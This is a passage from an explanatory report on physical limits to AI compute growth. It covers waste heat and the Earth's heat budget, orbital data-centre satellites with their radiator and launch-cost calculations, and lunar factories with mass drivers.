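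Future sites could be far larger. A planned 9-gigawatt data centre in Utah would have its own gas power station, which would turn only about 57% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The physicist Robert Davies estimates that the two together would release 16 gigawatts of heat into a single valley, according to Route Fifty's *Utah’s fragile desert could feel like the Sahara* (2026). That is nearly 100 times the power of the largest site in the Phoenix study, so the study's measurements are a poor guide to what would happen in Utah. Large sites also have to space out their coolers so that one row doesn't draw in hot air from another. Data centres built beside their own solar panels would have plenty of room for this, since Binder's panels deliver 40 watts per square metre and a gigawatt therefore needs 25 square kilometres of them.

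A warmer climate makes removing waste heat harder. More than half of the world's data-centre capacity is already at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought or water stress, according to *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026).

### The planet's heat budget

Wind can carry a data centre's heat out of a valley, but the Earth as a whole loses heat only by radiating it into space. Sunlight arrives at 1,361 watts per square metre, the Earth's disc covers 1.275 × 10^14 square metres, and the planet reflects about 30% of the light. It therefore absorbs:

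1,361 × 1.275 × 10^14 × 0.7 ≈ 121 petawatts

The Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates nearly the same amount. People use energy at a rate of 18 to 20 terawatts, which adds about 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.9 watts per square metre, or 2 petawatts over the whole Earth. Releasing 2 petawatts of extra heat would therefore push the climate about as hard. To get rid of it, the planet has to warm until it radiates that much more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, and the Earth radiates to space as if it were at 255 kelvin, so the warming is roughly:

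(255 / 4) × (3.9 / 238) ≈ 1 °C

Feedbacks, mainly from extra water vapour, raise this to about 3 °C. This would add to the warming that greenhouse gases have already caused. Two petawatts is a reasonable marker for severe damage, though not a sharp threshold. Forethought's rough ceiling for energy capture on Earth, 3,000 times today's use, is nearly 30 times higher.

Going from 19 terawatts to 2 petawatts takes only 6.7 doublings. AI data centres alone, starting from about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2026, would need 15 doublings to reach the same level.

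| What grows | Doubling time | Time to reach 2 petawatts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's power use, at the recent pace | 1 year | 15 years |
| AI's power use, at the planned growth of EUV machine output (30% a year) | 2.6 years | 40 years |
| All energy use, doubling annually | 1 year | 6.7 years |
| All energy use, at Binder's rate for today's methods | 1.2 years | 8 years |
| All energy use, at the limit of Binder's solar design | 16 days | 15 weeks |
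| AI's power use, at the same limit | 16 days | 34 weeks |

The times for all energy use start when the economy is already growing at full speed, so they exclude the conversion of today's industry, which would add several years. They also assume that every watt used adds a watt of heat, which is roughly right for fuels but not for solar power.

In the fastest case, rising temperatures would give little warning. When waste heat reached 2 petawatts, most of the heat ever released would be only weeks old, and all of it together would have warmed the top 70 metres of the ocean by about 0.04 °C. Four more doublings would take nine weeks and bring the release to 32 petawatts, which is close to a hard physical limit. Climate models suggest that a planet with oceans cannot radiate more than about 280 to 300 watts per square metre, because water vapour blocks the rest, and that with more heat than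 this to shed, it would keep warming until its oceans had boiled away. Solar panels on land could not supply 32 petawatts, but fusion reactors might.

### Solar panels on bright and dark ground

Nuclear and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is new heat. A typical reactor turns a third of its heat into electricity, so it adds three watts of heat for every watt it delivers. A gas plant like the one in Utah would add 1.75 watts. Burning gas also emits carbon dioxide, which within months traps more heat than the combustion released.

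Solar panels mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The new heat is the light that the ground used to reflect and the panels absorb. Suppose a bright desert reflects 40% of the sunlight, the panels reflect 10%, and the site receives Binder's average of 200 watts per square metre:

- The bare desert reflects 80 watts and absorbs 120.
- The panels reflect 20 watts and absorb 180. They deliver 40 of these as electricity, which becomes heat at the data centre, and the other 140 become heat on the spot.

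Each square metre of panel therefore adds 60 watts of heat and delivers 40 watts of power, so every watt delivered adds 1.5 watts of heat. In general:

added heat per watt = (ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) / share of sunlight delivered

| Source | Heat added per watt delivered | Power available for 2 petawatts of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 3 watts | 0.7 petawatts |
| Efficient gas plant | 1.75 watts | 1.1 petawatts |
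| Solar, ground reflecting 40% | 1.5 watts | 1.3 petawatts |
| Solar, ground reflecting 25% | 0.75 watts | 2.7 petawatts |
| Solar, ground reflecting 15% | 0.25 watts | 8 petawatts |

The last figure is more than all the world's land could supply with Binder's panels. The advantage of solar power depends heavily on where the panels go, and the sunniest places often have ground that reflects a lot of light. Because of losses in storage and transmission, Binder's full system needs about 1.5 times as many panels for each watt delivered, which would raise the added heat in the desert example from 1.5 to about 2.3 watts. However, the example overstates the added heat by assuming that all the light the desert reflects escapes to space, when the air absorbs some of it.

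Balbi and Lingam also include this darkening effect, but their formula assumes that panels convert all the sunlight they absorb. Real panels convert about a quarter, so they darken several times as much ground for the same power.

### Reflecting sunlight elsewhere

People could offset some of the heat by making another part of the planet brighter. A film that reflects 75% of sunlight, laid over dark ground that reflects 15%, would send back an extra 120 watts per square metre in the same sunshine. Half a square metre of film would therefore cancel the heat from one square metre of desert panels. An industry that can install panels by the square kilometre could presumably install film as well. But the film would kill whatever grew beneath it, and large bright and dark patches could shift winds and rainfall.

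Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would use no land. Offsetting 2 petawatts would mean permanently reflecting a little over 1% more of the incoming sunlight, which is close to the peak effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. That eruption cooled the world by about half a degree, but its particles fell out within a couple of years, so the spraying would have to be continuous. This could weaken monsoons and damage the ozone layer. If the spraying stopped while the computers kept running, much of the warming it had offset would arrive within a few years. Spraying also cannot keep up with exponential growth for long, because each doubling of the heat requires twice the reflection.

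### Does heat become the main bottleneck?

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, March 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to absorb heat will limit AI more than data or capital will in the coming decades. The paper gives no growth rate and no number for the planet's limit, so its claim is hard to test. If AI's heat doubled every year, it would reach 2 petawatts around the end of 2041, which fits the paper's timing.

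Power stations and chip factories cannot keep up that pace for long at their present rates of expansion. If AI's power use grew only as fast as ASML plans to expand EUV production, heat would not become a problem for 40 years. Chips and power will therefore limit AI's growth well before heat does, unless full automation removes those limits. If it does, Zhu and Zhu could easily be proved right within years.

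They also hope that AI will offset its heat by eliminating energy that people waste. Planning better routes for the world's 40,000 large ships, for example, would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. But such savings cannot exceed the 19 terawatts that people now use, and AI's own power use would pass that level after 8.3 doublings. Even if AI eliminated all human power use, this would free only about 1% of a 2-petawatt budget.

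The desert example contradicts Zhu and Zhu's claim that solar power is "thermodynamically safe". A warmer planet radiates more heat, and the physical limit is more than ten petawatts away, which also contradicts their description of the Earth's heat outlet as nearly at maximum capacity. Their warning that ecosystems may change abruptly is more reasonable, but they don't estimate how much heat that would take.

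Heat has little effect on how fast compute can grow before it reaches the ceiling. Cooling equipment is simple and quick to make. In Binder's solar design, the coolers for the batteries contribute only about 3% of the burden that factories place on growth. Zhang and colleagues find that a well-designed data centre needs only 7 to 8% more electricity than its computers use, including losses in power distribution. Heat does limit how much power the industry can eventually use on Earth, but more efficient chips would allow further growth in compute with no extra heat.

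### Who would enforce a limit

No physical barrier would stop companies at 2 petawatts. A company that adds a gigawatt gets all the computing from it and warms the world by perhaps a millionth of a degree, so governments would have to set the limit. They barely regulate heat now, even locally. Harper notes that no major data-centre market requires developers to assess a data centre's effect on temperature before building it. Cities could require better cooling designs or buffer parks before granting permits, as Arizona State University suggests, but that would protect only the neighbours. Countries' pledges under the Paris climate agreement cover greenhouse gases but not direct heat.

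A worldwide cap would be easy to monitor. An economy running on a petawatt of solar power would need about 25 million square kilometres of panels, nearly three times the area of the Sahara, and satellites can also detect the heat of power stations. Getting rivals to accept a cap is much harder. Binder argued in the interview with Moorhouse that competition makes any restraint on growth unstable. A country that kept to its quota would also suffer the same warming as countries that exceeded theirs.

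Governments would probably have to agree on a limit in advance, because the heat could grow faster than they can negotiate. If talks took two years, annual doubling would quadruple the heat. With a doubling every 16 days, it would reach 2 petawatts within four months of the start. Waste heat is in one respect easier to control than carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, because the heat stops as soon as the machines do. Governments could therefore reverse an overshoot quickly if they still had the power to switch the machines off.

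## Data centres in orbit

A satellite radiates its heat into space, so computing in orbit would use little of the Earth's heat budget. AI companies are interested for more immediate reasons. Sunlight in orbit can be almost constant, and the companies wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection or get local approval for a site.

### How a data-centre satellite works

Most proposals use an orbit that follows the line between day and night, passing near both poles. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of this orbit, just enough to keep it facing the Sun all year. A solar panel there produces 3 to 5 times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). The panel also needs very little battery storage and no protection from the weather.

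The panels power AI chips much like those used in data centres on the ground. Liquid carries heat from the chips to a radiator, a large thin panel that gives it off as infrared light. Laser links connect the satellite to its neighbours. Elon Musk argues that the satellite is easier to design than SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites because it has no complicated antennas (Grush and Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*).

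Permits are also simpler for data centres in orbit. A ground developer needs approval from local authorities at every site, while a satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and can then keep launching. But this may save less time than one would expect, since ground sites can also open quickly. Forethought notes that xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days by bringing its own gas turbines.

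### The main projects

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites (FCC, 2026). Its first design, AI1, is 20 metres tall and 70 metres wide with its panels open, according to SpaceX figures in TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). The computers on board would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Мільйон супутників для ШІ* (2026). The same article reports that SpaceX plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027 and expects one Starship rocket to carry 30 to 50 satellites.

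A million AI1s would supply about 120 gigawatts, roughly twice the capacity that AI data centres were on course to reach at the end of 2026.

On November 25, the FCC approved part of SpaceX's plan for up to 1 million AI satellites, deferred the rest, and set deployment milestones starting in 2033, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The licence requires all 1 million satellites to be in orbit by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

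Other projects are still testing a few chips. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would fly satellites in clusters, a kilometre or less apart, so that lasers could carry more data between them. On October 1, 2026, Google and the satellite company Planet Labs launched a refrigerator-sized prototype with four of Google's AI chips, according to *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026). The startup Starcloud put a 60-kilogram satellite with a single H100 into orbit in 2025. The company eventually wants to attach modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine, though Forethought considers its cost estimates too optimistic. In China, the Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them.

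### Starship's progress

Any of these projects would need cheap launches to grow, and Forethought finds that only Starship is on track to provide them in the next few years. Its closest competitors seem to be three to five years behind. Starship has two stages, a booster and a ship, and SpaceX intends to catch both at the launch tower and reuse them.

Starship flew four times between early 2026 and mid-November, on its 12th to 15th flights. On September 28 it reached orbit for the first time and released 26 Starlink satellites, its first working cargo (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii*, 2026). On November 14 the launch tower caught a returning ship for the first time, after more than 22 hours in flight (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). SpaceX lost that flight's booster, which exploded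 before splashdown according to EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026), although Xinhua mentions only a splashdown offshore.

SpaceX has caught both a booster and a ship, but never both on the same flight. It still has to show that a ship can fly again without expensive repairs. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem", since re-entry heats the ship's underside to more than 1,400 °C.

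### How large a radiator has to be

In a vacuum, the only way to lose heat is to radiate it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of surface emits:

P = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10^-8, and ε measures how well the surface emits, from 0 to 1. Forethought assumes a white paint with an ε of 0.92. At 20 °C, or 293 kelvin, one face emits 385 watts per square metre, so a panel that radiates from both faces emits 770.

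The panel also absorbs some heat. The paint takes in only 9% of sunlight, which comes to 123 watts if the panel faces the Sun, plus 9 watts of sunlight reflected by the Earth. The Earth also emits infrared light of its own. Forethought applies the same 9% to this and gets 5 watts, but that is a mistake, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Using 92% instead gives 53 watts. The net heat loss is then:

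770 − 123 − 9 − 53 = 585 watts per square metre

Forethought's figure is 633, so the correction makes the radiator about 8% less effective. The correction matters less at higher temperatures, because the radiator emits more heat while absorbing the same amount. The next table shows the results of the corrected formula for AI1 at its peak of 150 kilowatts.

| Radiator temperature | Heat lost per square metre | Area needed for 150 kW |
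|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 585 W | 256 m² |
| 40 °C | 818 W | 183 m² |
| 60 °C | 1,100 W | 136 m² |
| 80 °C | 1,437 W | 104 m² |

These areas would be roughly a tenth larger if both faces of the panel had the Earth in view.

The chips limit how hot the radiator can be. They automatically slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, and the coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip, so Forethought puts the practical maximum for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C. A compact radiator of 110 square metres could handle AI1's average load of 120 kilowatts at about 59 °C, just within that range. At 150 kilowatts it would have to reach 76 °C. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would lower both temperatures by 7 or 8 degrees. SpaceX could also let the chips run hotter or slow them down at peak times. AI1's cooling looks feasible, but a radiator that small would leave little margin.

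### Why two studies seem to disagree about cooling

Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes cooling sound much harder in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Turyshev calculates that one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square metres of radiator, in addition to 5,640 square metres of solar panels. That is 400 watts per square metre of radiator, about half to two-thirds of the corrected values for 20 to 40 °C. But a single face emits 385 watts per square metre at 20 °C, so most of the gap would disappear if Turyshev's figure is per square metre of radiating face and Forethought's is per square metre of panel that radiates from both faces.

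A large radiator can be light. Forethought's carbon-fibre panels weigh 2.4 to 3.6 kilograms per square metre, including pipes and pumps. At that weight, even Turyshev's 2,500 square metres per megawatt would weigh only 6 to 9 kilograms per kilowatt of computing.

| Radiator | Watts per kilogram | Kilograms per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 | 77 |
| NASA prototype panels, estimated for a full system | about 90 | 11 |
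| Forethought, cautious design at 20 °C | 175 (163 corrected) | 6 |
| Forethought, lighter design at 40 °C | 360 (341 corrected) | 3 |

The space station's radiators perform so poorly mainly because they are cold and because their designers had little reason to save weight. The ammonia coolant leaves them at about −40 °C. Warming a radiator from that temperature to 20 °C multiplies its emission by 2.5, and thinner panels account for the rest of Forethought's improvement.

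No one has flown a radiator that performs as well as Forethought's designs at anything close to the necessary scale. Forethought estimates that with radiators no better than the International Space Station's, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, but only $1.7 billion at $50. Cooling a data centre on the ground costs about $3 billion per gigawatt, so even these radiators would be affordable if launches became cheap enough.

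The two studies also give fairly similar weights for the rest of the satellite. Turyshev gets 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt for panels, batteries and radiators. Forethought's cautious design, which has almost no batteries, needs about 24, with 18 for the panels and 6 for the radiator. Adding the satellite's body, propulsion and other equipment brings Turyshev's total to 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

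### What launches would have to cost

SpaceX could launch cargo for about $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026. Forethought estimates Starship's eventual launch cost by assuming each rocket costs $90 million to build and spreading that over its flights.

| How often SpaceX reuses Starship | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $95 million | $475 |
| Booster 10 times, ship never | $41 million | $228 |
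| Both stages 10 times | $14 million | $93 |
| Both stages 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 |
| Both stages 100 times | $2.9 million | $19 |

Launch can't cost less than about $13 per kilogram, because of propellant and ground operations. SpaceX has flown a single booster of its older rocket, Falcon 9, as many as 33 times, but the rocket's upper stage never returns. Twenty-five flights per ship would therefore be a major achievement.

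Forethought's break-even launch price for orbit depends on which costs it compares. Orbital solar power becomes cheaper than a ground data centre's own solar and gas supply at around $250 per kilogram, and cheaper than any ground source at around $50. The $50 figure leaves out the batteries and backup that a solar farm on the ground needs to supply power at night. When Forethought includes everything a data centre needs, orbit breaks even at about $100.

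| One gigawatt of computing for five years | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar power with batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, $50 per kilogram and much lighter hardware | $30.3 billion |

Chips and servers account for $25.6 billion of the total cost in every case, so even the best orbital case is only about 18% cheaper than the best one on the ground. Cheaper power in orbit would not make compute much more abundant. Orbital data centres would matter more if ground sites became impossible to obtain.

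Turyshev's test is stricter. Power, cooling and buildings for a data centre on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To match that with a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, its owner can spend at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching it, before paying for communications, operations and failures. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times as much per kilogram.

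Forethought's numbers fit near the bottom of that range. Its ground data centres cost between $11,200 and $16,900 per kilowatt, excluding the computing hardware, which would allow $280 to $420 per kilogram to build and launch a satellite. If launch costs $100 per kilogram, $180 to $320 is left for construction. Forethought estimates that Starlink-style solar arrays, the heaviest part, cost about $70 per kilogram, so the budget looks achievable if the rest of the satellite isn't much more expensive. The two studies differ mainly in tone, because Turyshev assesses orbital data centres using the rockets of 2026, while Forethought assumes a version of Starship that SpaceX has not yet finished.

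### Failed chips

When a chip fails in a ground data centre, a technician replaces it. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. No one can make such repairs in orbit, so each failed chip also wastes the solar panels and radiator that served it.

Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year. At that rate, 62% would still work after five years, and an average of about 80% would be working over that period. To cover this loss, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and all the hardware except chips. The true failure rate in orbit could be higher or lower, because a satellite has no dust or humidity but has to survive a launch and years of radiation.

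Radiation seems manageable in low orbits. Google fired protons at one of its AI chips and saw the first memory irregularities at 2.7 times the dose that a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 kilometres. The chip had no permanent faults at 20 times the five-year dose. At 800 to 1,000 kilometres, however, Forethought expects chips to start degrading within one or two years even with shielding. The FCC has authorised SpaceX to use altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*), so the highest satellites would need much thicker shielding or more frequent replacement.

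Solar cells also wear out. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8% of their output each year, so a satellite has to launch with about 50% more solar capacity than it will need at the end of its life. More durable cells exist, but they cost roughly a hundred times as much per watt, and the chips will be out of date after five years anyway.

### Slow links

Thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step to train a leading model. Today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, which is far too little. Google's plan to fly satellites close together might raise the rate to 1,000 or 2,000 gigabits per second for each pair of transmitters, but the satellites would have to hold a tight formation while aiming lasers at one another. Starcloud's docked modules would avoid the problem, though no one has assembled anything that large in space.

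Running trained models in orbit is much easier than training them there, because a single satellite can answer a question without exchanging data with the others. The signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach the ground. Turyshev adds a limit on how much data a job may exchange with the ground per joule of computing, because clouds, scheduling and the satellite's position keep a link's average rate well below its peak. Text answers should fall well within this limit because they contain so little data, but jobs that send large amounts of video back and forth might exceed it.

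Data centres in orbit would therefore suit running models first and training them later, if at all. This restriction would matter less because companies could handle users' requests in orbit and keep the data centres on the ground for training.

### How many flights it would take

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, one gigawatt of computing weighs 40,000 tonnes and takes 400 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Launching 100 gigawatts a year would take 40,000 flights, or about 110 a day.

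Forethought expects a reusable Starship to carry 150 tonnes, which would reduce the number of flights to 73 a day. SpaceX's figures are similar or slightly better. Each flight would carry 30 to 50 AI1s, providing 3.6 to 6 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take 170 to 280 flights.

| Starship flights per year | Computing launched, 100 tonnes per flight | Computing launched, 150 tonnes per flight |
|---|---|---|
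| 4 (2026, to mid-November) | 10 MW | 15 MW |
| 145 (most that US regulators allow) | 0.36 GW | 0.54 GW |
| 1,095 (Forethought's slow scenario, 2031) | 2.7 GW | 4.1 GW |
| 10,000 (Forethought's fast scenario, 2028) | 25 GW | 38 GW |
| 40,000 | 100 GW | 150 GW |

SpaceX's Falcon launches rose from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, doubling every 22 months. At that pace, Starship would take 15 years to go from 145 flights a year to 40,000. The 145-flight limit comes from the Federal Aviation Administration's approvals for individual launch sites, but Forethought thinks the agency will probably raise it, given the current administration's support for the industry.

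In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030, and 18 ships each fly every six days in 2031. In its fast scenario, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in 2027, at least 48 ships make more than 10,000 flights in 2028, and orbital computing reaches 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Starship met the fast scenario's first condition in September 2026, when it began deploying Starlink satellites. But going from four flights in 2026 to 10,000 in 2028 would require a 50-fold increase two years in a row, which seems out of reach without far more capable AI. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of compute before 2030, but could receive much or even most new capacity during the 2030s.

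The satellites in a large network would also need constant replacement. If satellites last five years, keeping a million of them in orbit takes 200,000 new ones a year, 80 times as many as the roughly 2,500 Starlinks launched in 2025. At 30 to 50 satellites per flight, that is 11 to 18 flights a day. The old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere and leave aluminium oxide behind, which might damage the ozone layer. A million satellites would also be about 50 times the current number, which would increase the risk of a chain of collisions that could make some orbits unusable.

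### Whether rockets or chips run out first

AI data centres were on course to add about 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. Launching that much computing would take 8,000 to 12,000 Starship flights a year. Rockets limit how much computing goes into orbit until flights reach that rate, after which the supply of chips becomes the limit.

Forethought expects chips to be a tighter limit than rockets by the time orbital computing grows large. That would be true in its fast scenario, but in its slow scenario rockets would carry only about 4 gigawatts in 2031, less than a seventh of what the industry added on the ground in 2026. Rockets will therefore probably limit orbital computing well into the 2030s, unless AI speeds up their production. A shortage of rockets would not reduce the world's compute, however, as long as companies can still find power for their chips on the ground. Moving data centres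 to orbit changes where the chips run, but SpaceX would still have to buy them or make them at its planned Terafab.

With full automation, chips would probably be the limit rather than launches. If each ship flew once a day, 110 ships would be enough for 40,000 flights a year, and Boeing already builds about 40 of its 737 airliners a month. Launch pads would take more work. SpaceX has two Starship pads in Texas and three under construction in Florida, according to Spaceflight Now. It would need 37 to fly that often, even at its target of three flights a day from each pad. Robots could plausibly build the other 32 in less time than it takes to build and equip a chip factory.

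### The energy cost of leaving the Earth

Fast growth would run into a more basic problem. Each flight burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, a little over a fifth of it methane, which releases roughly 49 terajoules of heat. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 150 tonnes of satellites provide 3.75 megawatts. They have to run for this long to match the energy in the methane:

49 × 10^12 joules / (3.75 × 10^6 watts) ≈ 13 million seconds ≈ 151 days

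Binder's ground-based solar system has an energy payback time of 10.4 days. If an economy had to fuel its rockets with energy from its own satellites, a payback time of 151 days would limit its growth rate to 2.4 per year (a doubling every three and a half months), even if the rockets and satellites took no energy to make. Companies could grow faster for a while by using energy from the ground, but they would get far more power by using that energy to make ground panels. Halving the satellites' weight per kilowatt would cut their payback time to 75 days.

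Burning propellant also releases heat, which limits how much moving computers to orbit can reduce waste heat on the Earth. Over five years, a satellite uses about 12 times the energy in the methane that launched it. A network of constant size would therefore release about a twelfth as much heat on the Earth as the same computers would on the ground, which leaves room for three or four more doublings. But if the network doubled every year, most of its satellites would be new, and the heat from launching them would equal about 30% of the network's power. That leaves room for fewer than two extra doublings. To grow much further in space, industry would need far lighter satellites or ones it doesn't have to launch from the Earth, which is the main argument for making them on the Moon.

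## Factories on the Moon and beyond

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, while escaping the Moon's takes only 2.8. Starship burns about 330 megajoules of methane per kilogram of cargo just to reach low orbit.

### Launching without rockets

The Moon has no air, so satellites can be launched from a track on the ground. This long track, called an electromagnetic launcher or mass driver, is lined with magnetic coils. The coils switch on one after another and pull a carriage along until it reaches the Moon's escape speed, about 2.4 kilometres per second, and releases its load. On Earth, a satellite leaving such a track at escape speed, about 11 kilometres per second, would burn up in the dense air.

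The length of the track depends on how hard the satellite accelerates:

length = speed² / (2 × acceleration)

At an acceleration of 100 times the Earth's gravity, the track is 2.9 kilometres long and each launch lasts 2.4 seconds. For a four-tonne satellite, the coils must deliver an average of nearly 5 gigawatts, so the launcher must store energy between launches. At ten times the Earth's gravity, the launcher needs 29 kilometres of track but only a tenth of the power. SpaceX's AI1 design, with panels that open to 70 metres, might need the lower acceleration.

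A satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt of computing takes 113 megajoules per kilowatt to launch from the Moon, or about 226 if the launcher wastes half its electricity. The satellite generates the larger amount in 2.6 days. If it were launched from Earth on Starship, it would take 151 days to generate as much energy as the rocket's methane contains.

### What the Moon has and lacks

Lunar soil is about 40% oxygen and 20% silicon by weight, and most of the rest is iron, aluminium, calcium and magnesium. These elements are enough to make solar cells, glass and metal frames. But the soil contains very little carbon or nitrogen, so a lunar factory could not easily copy the best designs for Earth. Binder's fast-reproducing solar panels are mostly plastic, and Forethought's lightweight radiators are carbon fibre.

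Ice near the lunar poles contains both elements. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) consider the ice plentiful enough to start an industry, but they expect the industry to move to the asteroid belt as soon as it can because the ice is limited.

Each night on the Moon lasts two weeks away from the poles. Binder's solar design stores about 12 hours of output, and a lunar version would need to store nearly 30 times as much. A few peaks near the poles get sunlight most of the time, but they are small, so a factory that kept doubling would soon have to spread to darker ground.

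Lunar dust is sharp because no wind or water has worn it smooth. It scratches seals and bearings and clings to solar panels. Factories would also have no air or water to carry away heat, so every furnace and motor would need a radiator. Radiating a gigawatt of waste heat at 60 °C takes about a square kilometre of panels, and dust would make them absorb more sunlight.

### Announcements and hardware in 2026

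SpaceX told investors before its stock-market listing that it intends to build factories on the Moon. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these factories would make AI satellites from lunar materials and chips shipped from Earth, then launch them with a mass driver. On an earnings call in August, Musk said that robots would help build the factories, which would produce the satellites' solar panels and radiators (Wall, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, 2026). Musk has also said that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*.

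Musk gave the most ambitious figure in February, when he announced that lunar factories and a mass driver could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year, according to Universe Today. For comparison, AI data centres were on course to add about 0.03 terawatts in 2026. DFJ Growth's *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity's Future* gives SpaceX's ratio as a million tons of satellites per 100 gigawatts, or about 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, 1,000 terawatts a year would take 10 billion tonnes of satellites, roughly five times the weight of all the steel the world makes in a year.

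SpaceX was more cautious in its risk disclosures, warning that its lunar plans depend on unproven technologies and might never pay off, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Securities law requires such warnings, so they are weak evidence that SpaceX doubts the plan.

Patrick Suermann, an engineer at Texas A&M University, thinks the economics could work. In Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, he argues that launching from the Moon would save fuel, which he calls the most expensive part of a launch. But Forethought estimates that fuel accounts for at most $13 of Starship's launch cost of $93 per kilogram if each rocket flies ten times. The Moon's low gravity would matter more to an industry growing so fast that energy limited it.

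NASA is paying for the first steps towards a lunar base, though it wants the base for astronauts and research, not for manufacturing. On November 7 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion of cargo deliveries over the next decade. It also awarded $1.3 billion for other work, such as surveying the surface with drones. Even if NASA spends the full $10 billion on deliveries, it will average about $1 billion a year, whereas TSMC averaged about $30 billion a year on plants and equipment over five years.

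Some of the money would help with the Moon's obstacles. NASA is developing a nuclear-powered rover that can work through the long nights and look for ice in permanently shadowed areas, and it plans to buy parts for a solar tower that transmits power wirelessly, according to Xinhua's *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (2026). NASA intends to build up power, transport and communications between 2029 and 2032.

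The hardware is far behind these plans. Intuitive Machines landed spacecraft on the Moon in 2024 and 2025, but both tipped over (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts*). NASA's administrator wants ten cargo landings a year starting in 2027. Four landings planned for late 2028 will cost $600 million, or $150 million each (Kovac, 2026, *NASA unveils four new missions to help make its ambitious moon base*). Starship has not yet flown to the Moon, but leaked documents suggest that SpaceX is aiming for a crewed landing by September 2028 (Scientific American).

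### NASA's 1980 factory

A factory that could copy itself would need only one delivery from Earth. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a concept for one that a NASA study team developed in the summer of 1980. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, dig up soil, refine it, make parts and assemble them into more factories. The seed would include 12 tons of paving robots, 4.4 tons of mining robots and 4 tons of assembly and repair robots.

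The team's central problem was closure, the share of its own parts that a self-reproducing factory can make without imports. Self-reproduction means little when closure is low. A robot that only fits a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could be said to reproduce, but the rest of the new robot was built elsewhere. A factory with full closure could copy itself using only soil and sunlight.

Freitas and Gilbreath propose that designers list everything the factory needs, add machines to make whatever is missing, then repeat the process for those machines. The last few missing items are the hardest to supply, because making computer chips takes heavy, complicated equipment that would itself use much of the factory's output. The 1980 design therefore relied on the Earth for some parts.

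A self-copying machine can also be very slow. The same year, Freitas designed an interstellar probe whose 500-ton replicator would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would gather fuel slowly, according to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013).

### Starting smaller

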